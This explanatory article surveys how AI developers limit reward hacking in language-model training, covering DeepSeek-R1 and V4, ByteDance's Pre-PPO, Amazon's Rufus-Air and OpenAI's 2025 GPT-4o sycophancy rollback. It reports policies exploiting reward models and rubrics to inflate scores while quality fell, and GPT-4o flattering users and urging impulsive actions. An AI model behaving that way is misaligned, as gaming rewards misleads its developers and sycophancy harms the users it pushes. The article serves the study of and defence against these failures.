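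### Preference rewards for the last 400 steps

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model R1 mainly on checkable tasks. *DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature* in 2025, gives two reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek had observed that these models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them to counter this, as other developers do, takes a lot of computation and complicates the training process.

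An experimental version called R1-Zero shows how long a policy can keep improving on checked answers. DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps with a reward based only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it did less well at writing and answering general questions.

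For R1 itself, DeepSeek alternated supervised training with two stages of reinforcement learning. The second stage lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek added general questions and preference rewards only for the last 400, because it had found that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. It kept rule-based rewards for reasoning questions.

The hacking appeared in a supplementary experiment, where the score from the helpfulness reward model rose over about 700 steps while the policy solved fewer programming problems from the competition site Codeforces. This is direct evidence that long exposure does harm, but it comes from one training curve and doesn't show that 400 steps is the safe limit.

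The short duration probably did more than the KL penalty to limit reward hacking. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The second stage kept most of these settings.

To build the helpfulness reward model's training data, DeepSeek had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair of answers four times, with the order of the answers shuffled. It averaged the judgments and kept only the pairs with a clear winner, which left 66,000. It also made sure that preferred and rejected answers were about equally long overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour longer answers. Because the preference reward is based on DeepSeek-V3's judgments of helpfulness, it would reproduce any differences between those judgments and people's.

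The table shows R1's scores before and after the whole final stage.

| Benchmark | Before the final stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general questions) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (difficult user requests) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1,746 | 2,029 |

The largest gains in percentage points are on the two benchmarks that measure preference, and the programming scores show no sign of the damage seen in the supplementary experiment. But the table doesn't show how much the preference reward contributed, because the stage also included 1,300 steps without it. ArenaHard is a particularly favourable test because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using that benchmark's prompt format, although a different model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged the benchmark itself.

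DeepSeek lists this dependence on reliable rewards as a limitation. For tasks such as writing, it had no reward reliable enough for thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, so it used supervised examples and only a few hundred steps.

### Code first, then mathematics, then everything else

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether the choice and order of training prompts can hold off reward hacking. At ByteDance, they used two language models, of about 25 and 150 billion parameters, with both checkers and a generative reward model, which is a language model trained to compare two answers.

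This reward model compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means they are equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference is a known correct answer. Tasks such as creative writing have no correct answer, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model picks the best of several answers from the supervised model as the reference.

In a first trial, the researchers added 5 million new prompts to their original 1 million. Performance didn't improve, and test scores began to decline after about 3,500 steps. On roughly 90% of the new prompts, the policy's answers scored above 0.5, so they appeared to beat the references. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. Hacking was more common and more severe in answers with higher scores.

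They therefore ranked the new prompts by score within each type of task and kept only the lowest-scoring 10%, a selection they call Pre-PPO. A low score suggests the policy still has something to learn from the prompt and hasn't yet found a way to exploit the reward model on it. Keeping 20% or 50% made the results noticeably worse.

The second change was to train the policy on programming tasks alone at first, because passing a set of tests is harder to fake than the other measures of success. Shen and colleagues then added mathematics gradually, followed by the full mixture of tasks. They expected the policy to reach its best performance on tasks with less reliable rewards before hacking began. The table shows how long test scores kept rising under each kind of reward.

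| Source of the reward | Test scores improved until |
|---|---|
| Checker | The end of training |
| Comparison with a correct answer | About step 2,800 |
| Comparison with the supervised model's best answer, or a Bradley–Terry score | About step 2,100 |

The order fits expectations, but the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the task. Checkers graded tasks like programming, while creative writing had no correct answers to compare with. Writing might stop improving sooner for other reasons, such as the loss of variety that the researchers also observed during training.

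Together, the two changes raised the larger model's overall score from 34.0 to 35.4 on the harder of two test sets. Human evaluators gave it 67.6, compared with 64.4 for the model trained the ordinary way (p = 0.01). The gain in science and mathematics was also statistically significant, but the gains in programming and creative writing could be due to chance. Evaluators noticed more problems with how the new model's code was displayed.

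Most of the larger model's improvement came from choosing prompts with Pre-PPO, which alone brought the score to 35.1. Changing the order added only 0.3. In the smaller model, early practice had a clearer effect on programming, where the policy passed the ordinary method's plateau within 1,000 steps. Pre-PPO made no difference to the smaller model for the first 2,000 steps, but afterwards its scores kept rising while those from ordinary training levelled off. One would expect this if the selected prompts were harder to hack.

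Part of the benefit may come from learning fine distinctions before crude ones, apart from any effect on hacking. Checkers and comparisons with correct answers can tell apart two solutions that differ by only a few words. Without a correct answer, the generative reward model gave clearly different scores only to answers whose wording differed a lot. Shen and colleagues suspect that a policy that learns such crude distinctions first has more trouble learning fine ones later. They didn't order individual prompts from fine to crude, which would have tested this directly.

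### Saving the most exploitable reward for last

A year later, a team at Amazon used a similar order for a whole training process. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages that turn an openly available base model with 106 billion parameters into an assistant. After supervised training, the model trains on checkable mathematics and programming, then on instruction following and tasks with tools and web searches. Reinforcement learning on a preference reward comes last, so that the model trains for less time on a reward it can exploit.

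The developers ordered the stages by how easily the policy could game each reward. Instruction following comes fairly early, even though a language model rather than a program judges some of the answers, because the policy was already close to the desired behaviour and the developers expected little room for hacking. They saw no serious cases.

The final stage uses an openly available reward model with 8 billion parameters. The developers tried several sets of prompts in this stage. A varied set with complex instructions raised the reward only slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. An unfiltered set of shorter conversations harmed programming and instruction following. The developers removed the defective entries from this second set and used the remaining 75,815 prompts. They also penalised long answers and released the version from the stage's 29th iteration.

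The win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult user requests in the Arena-Hard benchmark, and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks that the developers monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. One search benchmark fell from 54.0% to 51.4%, while two others hardly changed. The base model's original developer had released its own assistant version, which still scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%.

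These scores measure what the last stage changed. They don't show that putting it last was better than putting it earlier, because the developers didn't compare the two orders. Chang and colleagues say their order worked but don't claim it is the best. They also point out that the order can't protect gains from earlier stages, since every later stage changes the same weights.

The developers did run a controlled test of GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can magnify small errors in a noisy reward. In the web search stage, where a language model judged the answers, they removed this division and changed nothing else. The policy's success rate on held-out questions was higher at every matched evaluation, ranging over training from 55.8% to 64.8% without the division and from 49.7% to 58.7% with it.

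### A language model that judges its own answers

DeepSeek has since abandoned the kind of preference model it used for R1. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy itself now judges answers to tasks that are hard to check, by reasoning about how well each answer meets a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek reports that this needs few human labels and makes the scoring highly robust, but it gives no measurements with that claim.

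A judge that shares its weights with the policy improves as the policy does, which avoids some of the delay of retraining a separate reward model. But if the policy can't detect a false argument when writing it, it may not detect it when judging it either.

Policies can still hack rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites work in which policies learned to meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their answers fell. One countermeasure randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so that the policy doesn't keep optimising the same rubric. *RubricArmor* itself describes a way to repair faulty rubrics before reinforcement learning gives the policy a chance to exploit them.

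DeepSeek also now trains separate specialists first, in areas such as mathematics and programming, each with its own rewards. The final model then writes answers and learns to match the probabilities that more than ten specialists assign to each next token. This matching step replaces an earlier stage in which one policy learned from a mixture of rewards. A faulty reward can therefore act directly on only one specialist, although a specialist that has learned to exploit its reward could still pass that behavior on to the final model.

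### A new signal that weakened an old safeguard

A developer can also upset the balance between rewards in a system that has worked for a long time. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year and had already had several major updates, so this was not a failure of early training.

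OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the adjustments together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

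Adding a new reward can have this effect even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.88 to 0.82. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.84 to 0.76. The two answers tie when ratings make up about 29%.

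OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It is based on the company's knowledge of its own training, and the published account includes no experiment that removes the adjustments one at a time. The failure of the safety checks is better documented. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had shaped the model, so they were poorly suited to revealing sycophancy.

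Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong. The update reached all users on 25 April. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.
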